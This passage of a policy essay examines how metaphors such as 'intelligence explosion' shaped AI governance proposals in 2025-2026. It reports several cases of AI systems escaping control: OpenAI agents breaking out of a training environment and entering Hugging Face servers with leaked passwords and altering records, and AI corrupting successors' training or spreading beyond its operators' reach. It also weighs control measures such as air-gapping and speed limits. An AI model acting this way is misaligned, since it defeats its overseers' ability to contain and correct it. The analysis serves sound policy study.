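| June 2025 | New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Definition of a safety incident | None | A model acting without a user's request |
| July 2025 | European Commission, code of practice | List of capabilities | None | Self-improvement, automating AI R&D |
| July 2025 | White House, AI Action Plan | Title | None of the four, but a race | AI |
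| Sept 2025 | California, SB 53 | Definition of catastrophic risk | None | Evading the developer's control |
| Feb 2026 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Section heading | None | "Loss of control" |
| Sept 2026 | The White House, executive order | Title | None | "Super Intelligence" |
| Nov 2026 | *Qiushi* | Argument, in one sentence | Explosion, or burst | "Autonomous iteration", "self-evolution" |

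### How "intelligence explosion" reached Washington

Before autumn 2026, mainly researchers used the phrase "intelligence explosion", and they used it in several ways. Forethought put it in the title of its March 2025 paper and used "technology explosion" and "industrial explosion" as section headings. Field and colleagues used both "Automating AI R&D" and "Intelligence Explosions" in the title of their interview study. CSET quoted Good's prediction at the start of its report but used "AI R&D automation" as its own term. According to the report, some observers see today's AI tools as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see them as a change as mundane as the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

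Economists have given "explosive" a mathematical definition. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* uses the word to mean growth that is faster than exponential, and derives the condition under which this happens. Readers can therefore check whether growth in the model is explosive without relying on the metaphor.

Other researchers did not use the metaphor in their titles and summaries. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) refers to "autonomous AI R&D". It cites a red line that international scientists suggested in 2024, under which AI could improve itself or other AI only if people explicitly approved and helped. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, discusses how much "AI capability acceleration" automated research will cause. IFP finds good evidence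 of rapid progress towards automation, but says the acceleration that would follow is less well understood. The word "explosion" would have obscured that distinction, because it covers both the automation and the acceleration.

The paper of 28 September brought the phrase to a much larger audience. It had more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Stan reports in *The window for action may close* (2026) that they wrote in a personal capacity and that the paper came from a University of Cambridge programme on AI science and policy.

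In their title, Chan and colleagues ask what happens if "automating AI R&D" triggers an "intelligence explosion", using the literal term for the cause and the metaphor for the effect. The paper's summary defines the metaphor at its first use and puts it in quotation marks twice, then uses it without them as an ordinary noun. The summary also recommends ways to "steer and constrain" an intelligence explosion. That makes sense if the term means many months of very fast progress, but not if it is taken literally, since people can't steer an explosion.

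Another sentence in the paper is much closer to the physical image: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." The definition supports a weaker version of this, since governments would have less time to act if progress took months instead of years. The "may" is important because the summary also recommends building the option to shut down high-stakes experiments, which would be useful only if people could still intervene.

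Stan quoted that sentence in an article for The Next Web, and the article's social media headline also used it. Olson (2026) ended his Axios report, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, with the same sentence. Axios also used part of it in an alternative headline, "'Window for action may close' if AI begins improving itself", which describes the process plainly instead of calling it an explosion. The Wall Street Journal seems to have preferred plain language too, since it filed its story under "urgent oversight of self-improving systems".

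Olson's article also shows how a forecast can become firmer as it is retold. Near the top, he reports the authors as saying that AI able to automate its own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion, though the summary uses "could". Further down, under "Reality check", he explains that the authors consider an explosion far from certain and lists what might prevent it. Only readers who got that far received an accurate account.

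In China, the web portal NetEase (网易) published *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026) on 4 October. The article said that a year of AI progress might shrink to five weeks, which corresponds to the tenfold acceleration in the paper's fast scenario, and that the "intelligence explosion" was closer than readers imagined. The headline translated "explosion" as 爆炸, the usual word for a bomb exploding, and put the phrase in quotation marks.

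**Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee** responsible for disaster management on 30 September, two days after the paper. He used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), the published text of his five-minute talk, does not use the words "explosion", "singularity", "event horizon" or "takeoff". He said that companies planned to "automate the AI research and development process itself", and gave this about a 50 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028.

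On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo described the scenario *AI 2027*, in which companies automate AI research and this causes "what you might call an intelligence explosion or the singularity". With the senators he used more familiar comparisons. He said people who now manage AI employees would become like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI. He compared investigators whom OpenAI had allowed to examine only one of several incidents to visitors to Jurassic Park who could ask about one dead worker but not about the other dinosaur escapes. These comparisons concern who is in charge and who can find out what is happening, which a Senate committee can do something about. Kokotajlo didn't explain his choice of words. It may have been tactical, or he may have thought it clearer.

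The lawmakers' proposals, as journalists reported them, also used other terms. Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban models that "recursively self-improve" until federal safeguards exist. Stan (2026) based her account on a CNBC report about a summary of the bill. Her title, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, quotes Khanna's description of the danger, which is alarming without the explosion metaphor.

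Sanders and Casar chose a different trigger. As Roll Call describes it, their bill would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Only the last of these is close to self-improvement. The rest of the definition covers what a system can do, regardless of how quickly its makers developed it. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) shortened the definition to AI that "exceeds human capabilities", which is broad enough to include a pocket calculator. Sanders also warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl, but he was comparing the amount of damage, not the growth of a chain reaction.

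A law that replaces a metaphor with a literal term still has to define that term. Anthropic's staff already approve code written mostly by AI, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as recursive self-improvement. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* raises a similar problem with the scientists' 2024 proposal, because the criteria for meaningful human approval are unclear. Lawmakers can resolve these questions by writing a better definition, which would help them more than asking whether an "explosion" has happened yet.

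Later in the autumn the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called for a joint select committee of Congress on AI, citing "the Danger of Automated AI R&D". The phrase comes from the full title of *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, whose summary also uses the literal term "automated AI R&D" while describing a potential threat to the world.

The metaphor of pace was also spreading in Washington. A July 2026 statement was called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Kokotajlo told the senators that Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". IFP treats building the option to "pace" as a policy argument to assess. The word suggests a runner or a pace car, so it implies that someone can set the speed and that slowing down needn't mean stopping. Officials who think in terms of pace can ask how fast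 is too fast, which makes little sense to ask if they think of AI as a bomb.

The next table covers research, advocacy and proposed legislation. For the bills, it records the wording that journalists reported.

| Date | Who | Metaphor | Where | Literal term beside or instead of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Forethought | Explosion | Title and headings | Progress in AI capabilities |
| April 2025 | *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* | None | Title and abstract | Autonomous AI R&D |
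| Jan 2026 | CSET | Explosion | Quotation from Good | AI R&D automation |
| Feb 2026 | Field and colleagues | Explosion | Title | Automating AI R&D |
| 2026 | IFP | None | Title and main findings | Automated AI R&D, capability acceleration |
| 23 Sept 2026 | Sanders and Casar, bill | None | Reported ban | Superintelligence |
| 28 Sept 2026 | Chan and colleagues | Explosion | Title, definition and argument | Automating AI R&D |
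| 28 Sept 2026 | Khanna, planned bill | None | Reported ban | Recursively self-improve |
| 30 Sept 2026 | Kokotajlo | None | Spoken testimony | Automating AI R&D |
| Late 2026 | Center for American Progress | None | Title and summary | Automated AI R&D |

"Explosion" is the only one of the four metaphors in either table, but "takeoff" appears in commentary. On 21 September, Clark (2026) summarised a strategy paper by RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, in *Import AI 473*. Clark wrote about "the next phase of the AI takeoff", while the phrases he quoted from RAND refer to an "uncertain path" and a "transition" to superintelligence. A reader who knew the paper only from his newsletter might easily attribute "takeoff" to RAND.

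By late November the economics writer Noah Smith thought the explosion had taken up too much of the discussion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) wrote that almost every conversation about AI safety he heard in San Francisco was about whether recursive self-improvement was near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He suspected this was "the wrong frame". But Smith introduced the explosion through Vinge's novels, in which AI becomes "godlike nearly instantaneously" after reaching a threshold. Chan and colleagues define it as years of progress in months or less, so ruling out the event in the novels would not rule out the one they describe.

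### One sentence in *Qiushi*

*Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's essay on 16 November. The sentence about 智能爆发 ("intelligence explosion") ends a list of risks that cross borders. The list begins with faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on cities' water and power systems, and weapons whose errors could escalate a conflict. Qing then writes that, more alarmingly, the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warns that during 智能爆发, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

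智能 means "intelligence", but 爆发 is harder to translate. Chinese speakers use it for volcanic eruptions, outbreaks of war or disease, and sudden bursts of growth. "Explosion" isn't a mistranslation, since 爆发 also appears in the Chinese name for the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animal appeared over millions of years. But 爆炸, the word in the NetEase headline, has different connotations because it is used for explosions of bombs and leaking gas.

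| | 爆炸 | 爆发 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical examples | A bomb, a gas leak | A volcano, an epidemic, a war |
| How long it lasts | An instant | Days to years |
| What people can do once it starts | Clear up afterwards | Contain it, treat it or negotiate |

The English translation of 智能爆发 also affects which theory a reader thinks Qing accepts. "Intelligence explosion" is a recognised term, so an English reader will assume that Qing is endorsing Good's argument. "Burst of intelligence" could just describe how quickly AI has improved lately. Qing writes "in the course of" 智能爆发, without an "if", a definition or quotation marks, which could mean either that Qing takes a future explosion for granted or that the burst is already under way.

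The surrounding text offers some support for the stronger reading. English-language warnings typically describe AI that improves itself and then develops its own goals, and an earlier paragraph describes advanced AI agents as showing signs of continuous "self-evolution". But NetEase had used the more literal 智能爆炸 only six weeks earlier, so anyone who wanted to refer unmistakably to Good's idea could have used that term. Both readings carry the same warning about human survival, and since the evidence doesn't settle which is right, a careful translator would give both.

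Qing also describes AI's abilities with 跃迁, a word physicists use for an atom's jump between energy levels, though most readers would take it to mean only "leap". In the last paragraph, Qing compares AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and urges people to ride it well. This image fits Qing's demand for human control much better than an explosion would, because the horse, though fast and possibly dangerous, has a rider.

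Readers also disagree about how much the essay matters. jacquesthibs quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, as calling it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen three days later, which may have added to the interest. But jacquesthibs adds that some people may take the essay as the journal's own view, not as a change of policy, and that it doesn't call for slowing AI down.

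Much in the text supports the more cautious reading. The warning is one sentence in a long essay, and Qing spends more space on unequal access to AI, citing a World Bank figure that a few developed countries hold 87 percent of large models. The passage about keeping AI under human control closely follows Xi's July speech at the World AI Conference, which ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes in translation. The sentence about 智能爆发 has no counterpart in the part of the speech that ChinaTalk quotes, so it is more newsworthy than the rest of the essay, but there is less evidence that Xi backs it. Its publication is significant because it shows that a writer in the Party's leading journal can warn of human extinction, but it doesn't show that the government has adopted the theory behind the warning.

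Chinese companies are discussing recursive self-improvement in plainer terms. According to jacquesthibs, Tencent's chief AI scientist has called it "a very plain idea", and the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

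## Do the metaphors change which rules are proposed?

A metaphor can influence a rule without appearing in it. A legislator who pictures AI progress as an explosion might write a bill about "automated AI research" and still give it provisions like those that govern dynamite. Metaphors are scarce in laws and bills, but that doesn't show they had no effect, so it is worth comparing them with the measures people have proposed.

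The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 review, *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, and noted what each would draw policymakers' attention to. "Product" suggests safety regulations, "weapon" suggests proliferation and the laws of war, and "therapist" suggests confidentiality. The 55 do not include "singularity," "explosion," "event horizon" or "takeoff." Most describe what AI is or what people use it for, while those four terms describe how fast it might change and whether anyone could stop it.

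### Where an analogy can affect policy

Maas describes five stages at which an analogy can matter, starting with invention. Some scholars think engineers kept working on electric cars after General Motors abruptly cancelled its EV1 partly because they had come to see the car as a "computer on wheels". Analogies then influence which academics study a technology, which of its problems reach the political agenda, and which remedies politicians consider. For example, vivid accounts of injuries helped campaigners against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, but have achieved less against "killer robots".

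Maas's case is most convincing at the last stage, the courtroom. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the software a "collage tool" that stores compressed copies of their pictures. Defenders of the software compared it to an art inspector who measures every picture and keeps none. Copyright law already has rules about copies, so a judge who accepts one of these comparisons has decided much of the case. Comparisons could also matter under the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. A court might extend that protection to a chatbot if it likens the chatbot to a search engine, but might deny it if it treats the chatbot as an author.

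"Explosion" can't work this way, because no existing law depends on whether AI progress counts as an explosion. The physical metaphors would have to influence policy earlier, by shaping the agenda and the choice of remedies, and the evidence for that is thinner. Maas relies on historical cases such as "cyberspace", where the metaphor's effect is hard to separate from other influences, and on the 2011 experiment that described crime as a beast or a virus, whose effect shrank or disappeared in later versions.

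### From an image to a rule

If people reason from the source of a metaphor, each image should lead to its own kind of rule.

| Image | What it implies | Rules that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Nobody can stop it after ignition | Thresholds, isolation, action before it starts |
| Takeoff | Speed builds up, and a pilot can abort early | Speed limits, instruments, time to prepare |
| Event horizon | Crossing is permanent and may go unnoticed | A ban, with a wide safety margin |
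| Singularity | Our models of the world stop working | Distrust of forecasts, plans that keep options open |

We can check whether people who use a word go on to propose the rules in its row. We can also check whether the literal forecast, that AI may soon do most AI research and then improve much faster, would support the same rules without the metaphor.

The words often fail the first check. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord lists possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement, such as careful monitoring, a limit on how much capabilities may increase per month, enforced pauses at particular capability levels, and bans on some approaches. These restrictions fall in three rows of the table, although the title mentions only explosions. The RAND paper that Clark summarised under the word "takeoff" recommends a strategy of "Freedom of Action", which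 means spending money now to keep options open because nobody knows how events will unfold. This advice belongs in the singularity row.

### Speed limits, reports and sealed networks

Chan and colleagues put "intelligence explosion" in the title of their September 2026 paper, so their recommendations are a good place to look for the metaphor's influence. One of the most prominent recommendations in their summary is "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth". A speed limit fits the metaphor of a takeoff, or a road, much better than that of an explosion.

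It also fits the mathematics of their fast scenario, in which the first doubling of software efficiency takes four and a half months and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the last. Adding up the doublings, the time until they take only a fraction *f* as long as the first is

4.5 × (1 − *f*) / (1 − 0.76) = 18.75 × (1 − *f*) months

Progress is therefore twice as fast as today after about nine months (*f* = 0.5) and ten times as fast after about 17 (*f* = 0.1). A limit of twice today's pace would have no effect for the first nine months. Over the next seven and a half, it would keep progress from becoming another five times faster. A regulator would have some time to see progress approaching the limit, but not enough to start designing one then.

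The literal forecast supports a speed limit well, because a limit gives safety researchers and legislators time that automated research would otherwise take away. It doesn't show that the limit would do more good than harm. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that slower progress would delay benefits such as new medical treatments, and that a government could abuse the power by slowing every company except a favoured one.

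They also want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending among human researchers, computers for experiments, and computers that run AI researchers. Economists need the spending figures to estimate r, the number that determines whether automated research would speed up or slow down. None of these requests depends on the explosion metaphor. The reports would be most useful to people who doubt that an explosion is coming, because they are the ones who have to prove a prediction.

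Isolation is the recommendation that looks most like a rule for explosives. Chan and colleagues suggest that some automated research should take place on "air-gapped" networks, which have no connection to the internet, both to stop thieves copying a model's weights and to contain AI systems that try to escape. They cite OpenAI's own account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face as evidence of the danger of escape. That incident explains the proposal better than the metaphor does, because it is a good reason to isolate such systems even if AI progress never accelerates, while the forecast about automated research would not be a sufficient reason on its own.

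Other recommendations come from military strategy and are unrelated to the four words. Chan and colleagues want governments to run war games and to make clear whether they would try to deter another country from scaling up automated research.

### Bans and brakes

The people who proposed bans in September 2026 didn't mention an event horizon, although that metaphor should lead to bans. Khanna's planned ban on recursive self-improvement would last only until federal safeguards exist, whereas a black hole's event horizon never becomes safe to cross. The literal description, automated AI research, supports the bill directly because that is roughly what it would regulate.

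The ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar proposed needs a different argument. The bill would prohibit a superintelligence even if human researchers built it slowly, with no feedback loop, so its supporters have to show that people couldn't control such a system or regain control after losing it. Chan and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. An AI with harmful goals could corrupt the training of its successors, or AI systems could spread to computers outside their operators' reach and form networks that are difficult to shut down. Engineers can examine whether computer systems could do either of these things, and comparing AI to a black hole doesn't make either more likely.

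Many people inside the companies have asked for something milder than a ban. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they signed a statement in July asking the American government to help build tools for controlling the pace of AI development. According to The Decoder, the statement says that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research, that capabilities might advance faster than anyone's ability to control the resulting systems, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. This is the clearest case of the literal forecast leading to a policy proposal, because the statement's argument relies only on that forecast and on competition.

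### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on AI's ability as well as its speed. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* justifies these limits as a way to preserve humanity's control over its own future. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes the two principles that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

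These thresholds resemble the critical mass of uranium, except that they would change, while a critical mass is fixed by physics. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI thinks the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The forecast about automated research doesn't by itself justify such a limit, because the limit would apply equally to a very capable AI that took people fifty years to build. OpenAI justifies it by arguing that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is close to Vinge's idea that people can't see past the arrival of greater minds, although OpenAI uses it to argue for a limit.

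Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time because an agent had escaped from a training environment, and it says the pause cost it commercially. But that voluntary pause doesn't show that OpenAI would accept a limit set by someone else.

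OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. For each fragment of text, the model gives a probability *p* to the fragment that actually comes next. The average of −ln *p* is the model's *loss*, and perplexity is exp(loss). If a model gives the right fragment a probability of 1/8 every time, its loss is ln 8 and its perplexity is 8, the same as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would bar companies from going below a set perplexity without proving their safeguards.

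In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict or compress a huge body of data, so better prediction is the key thing to track. He published OpenAI's internal figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts data, as one measure among several. He also quotes someone at METR who was unsure whether perplexity was the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than counting computing power. Much of the acceleration in AI research comes from more efficient algorithms, which a limit on computing power alone would not address.

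Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks to a limit based on loss. It would miss much of what makes a model capable, because loss describes the model before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which it learns to write code and solve scientific problems. The limit would also be easy to game, and it would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where it wouldn't apply.

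Those objections are serious for anyone worried about automated AI research, because such research depends on writing code and solving problems. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how much they speed up research. Kaplan states the aim in literal terms: "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". A measure suited to this aim would include the share of research that AI does and how much AI speeds it up. These are among the figures that Chan and colleagues want companies to report.

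Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about which quantity to limit, and it is hard to see how a metaphor could help them choose. "Takeoff" might remind them that they need a way to measure, but they can't use it to judge whether perplexity is a good measure.

### Inspectors on the nuclear model

Calls for an AI agency like those for nuclear energy seem to be the clearest case of a physics metaphor becoming a policy. In a 2023 post, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. They also suggested that companies might agree to limit the yearly growth of AI capabilities, so the idea of a speed limit is at least three years older than the paper by Chan and colleagues.

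People can compare AI with nuclear technology because both have civilian and military uses, could cause a catastrophe across borders, and depend on equipment that few countries can make. People also compare automated research to a chain reaction, and only that comparison is a metaphor about how AI progresses. The other similarities would support inspections even if AI improved at a steady rate.

Maas points out that people make different assumptions depending on which organisation they take as a model. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites. CERN, the European physics laboratory, pools money and scientists. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews evidence, and the World Trade Organization administers trade rules. A politician who asks for "an IAEA for AI" assumes that the main task is checking what others do, while one who asks for "a CERN for AI" assumes that countries should build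 AI together.

The IAEA comparison is weakest on what inspectors can count. Nuclear material is scarce, heavy and radioactive, and the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors could count AI chips too, but a model's weights are a file, which a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. The IAEA's timetable would also be too slow for governments that expect years of AI progress in months. The agency opened in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs, and its inspections became widespread only in the 1970s.

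Chan and colleagues use a more modest nuclear model, the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. They propose placing similar auditors inside some AI companies. Their other example is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, whose examiners work inside large American banks. Banks have resident examiners because outsiders can't otherwise tell what risks they are taking. That reason doesn't depend on nuclear physics, and it also applies to AI companies, which use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them. The literal forecast therefore supports resident auditors at least as well as the nuclear comparison does, though it gives less support to an international agency, because the case for one depends on rivalry between countries.

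### What else could explain the proposals

The timing of the proposals suggests that events influenced them more than vocabulary did. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It disclosed at the same time how much of its code Claude was writing. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed the break-in at Hugging Face, and the employees' statement appeared within days. Sanders and Casar announced their ban on 23 September. The paper that brought "intelligence explosion" to a much larger audience did not come out until 28 September.

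Headlines about an "intelligence explosion" can't have caused proposals that came before them. Good's phrase could still have had a slower influence, since AI researchers had known it for decades and some founders of AI companies may have taken their first worries from it. But the phrase was available in 1965, 2008 and 2025, and demands for a brake on AI development multiplied when companies had new figures and a serious incident to discuss.

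Fortune's September report on OpenAI's research data (2026) mentions both many safety experts' fear of an "intelligence explosion" and OpenAI's admission that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. A legislator who read the report could have found the admission more alarming than the phrase. That same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). His position gives the warning weight regardless of how he words it.

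Pachocki used different images for different subjects. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), a June plan for sharing AI's benefits, opens by describing electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. In September he called his warning "An Alien Mind". In November, when he was proposing a measurement, he described AI as a compressor. It seems more likely that he chose each image to suit what he wanted to say than that the images changed which policies he proposed.

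In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) names two triggers for September's wave of concern: the Hugging Face incident and the public resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Coxon warned, in literal rather than metaphorical terms, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Party politics explains why politicians who use the same word propose different policies. Trump and Sanders both talk about superintelligence, but Trump wants America to win the race to it and Sanders wants to ban it. Sanders has spent his career opposing the power of large companies, and Trump has presented most technologies as contests with China. Their views of business and China predict their AI policies much better than their vocabulary does. Money also influences policy. Fortune reported in April that OpenAI executives had led lobbying through Leading the Future, a political fund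 that supports rules the industry likes, while the company was publishing ideas for stricter ones.

### The case against the words

Critics mainly complain that talk of superintelligence and explosions distracts governments from present harms, makes the technology seem inevitable, and benefits AI companies.

O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) makes all three. On distraction, he contrasts warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm directs with the hypothetical victims of a future machine, and argues that rules increasingly favour the latter. His example is the Biden administration's executive order, which mentioned labour and civil rights but placed its firmest duties on the developers of very large models. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, explains why this might happen. A government could in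 theory deal with both kinds of danger, but its attention, staff and political capital are limited.

Hoes and Gilardi found that readers can worry about both present harms and superintelligence, but their experiments didn't test whether concern about superintelligence distracts governments. To support that claim, a critic would need to find a proposal on workplace surveillance or biased software that failed because officials were busy with superintelligence. Neither essay contains such an example. The EU's AI Act is evidence against the claim, since it regulates both present harms and the risks of advanced models, as O'Sullivan acknowledges.

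O'Shaughnessy also asks whether fear of superintelligence leads governments to accept costly measures, such as licences that small companies can't afford, and whether it moves decisions into closed security meetings that exclude civil rights groups. Officials should still ask both questions about a speed limit or a secret red line. His view that the danger was speculative is less convincing now. He wrote before AI systems did much research and said that evidence might emerge later, and some of it has.

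O'Sullivan directs his argument about inevitability at executives who talk about AI as a force of nature. "When tech leaders say we can't stop progress," he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us." His criticism applies well to "event horizon" and "explosion", which both suggest that human choices stop mattering, but less well to "takeoff". These words may not make the public feel helpless, since the German experiment on climate thresholds found no such discouragement. O'Sullivan also makes the common mistake of attributing the idea of machines improving their own design to von Neumann, though Ulam's 1958 sentence doesn't mention it.

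The charge that the talk serves the companies was strong in 2023, because they favored rules for products that didn't yet exist, which would cost them very little. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever asked governments not to apply the standards they wanted for superintelligence to "technology far below this bar", in a passage The Decoder quoted. O'Shaughnessy observes that the White House's voluntary commitments that year covered only models more powerful than any then in use, and that Altman told Congress that his licensing scheme was not meant for existing ones.

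By late 2026 the picture was more mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic had published figures that help their competitors, and a binding speed limit would cost them a great deal. But OpenAI's proposal has no initial limit and no enforcer, and shared rules could protect today's leaders from anyone trying to catch up. O'Sullivan suggests that developers could be required to show that their systems are safe before deploying them, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. He objects to the way people who fear an intelligence explosion talk about it, but he accepts two of the measures they want.

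Sinha is more concerned with words that make software seem human. When a language model invents a court case, companies say it "hallucinated", as though it normally perceived the truth. The model predicted likely text, as it also does when it gets a fact right. Sinha finds the same fault in descriptions of the Hugging Face incident as a "sandbox breakout" by "rogue" agents. Sinha suggests saying instead that automated agents got past internal barriers, used leaked passwords to enter another company's servers, and altered the records. This plain account supports better security, isolation and mandatory incident reports at least as strongly as the dramatic one.

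The plain description of a language model as a text predictor is also compatible with different levels of worry. Sinha uses it to lower inflated expectations, while Pachocki uses it to argue that companies should limit how good their models become at prediction.

### The case for the words, and some replacements

People who defend the term "intelligence explosion" argue that it names something real. Forethought expects AI that can replace human researchers to compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months, and thinks this would cause many problems besides AI taking control. "Automated AI research" doesn't convey that. It could describe ordinary office software, so a minister reading a briefing quickly might put the issue off. "Intelligence explosion" at least makes it clear that delay is dangerous.

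In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) keep the word "explosion" but reject the idea of one enormous mind improving itself. They expect intelligence to grow through many AI systems and people interacting. That suggests rules for how groups of AI agents deal with one another, rather than controls on a single self-improving system.

Every replacement also hides something.

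| Term | What it makes clear | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Feedback and speed | That it could take many months, with people making decisions throughout |
| Automated AI research | What the AI does, and what to measure | That progress might accelerate |
| Recursive self-improvement | The loop | The people, chips and money it needs, since "self" suggests one machine acting alone |
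| Capability acceleration | The change in speed | The cause |
| Loss of control | The harm | How it would come about |
| Superintelligence | The level of ability | How fast or by what route AI gets there |
| Pacing the frontier | That someone can choose the speed | That the right speed might be zero |

Maas warns that courts in many countries interpret a legal term by its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts mean by it. Since Trump's order, American agencies have used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so an American statute that relied on "superintelligence" without defining it could cover almost any software with AI in it.

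Defenders of the explosion metaphor are right that the plainest term leaves out the reason for urgency, but "self-accelerating AI research" conveys it without the metaphor. The phrase states both the cause and the effect, and a sceptic can dispute it by showing that the research isn't accelerating. It still needs the qualifier "possible", and it would make a poor headline. A law using the phrase would also need to include numbers, such as the share of research that AI does and how long each doubling of efficiency takes.
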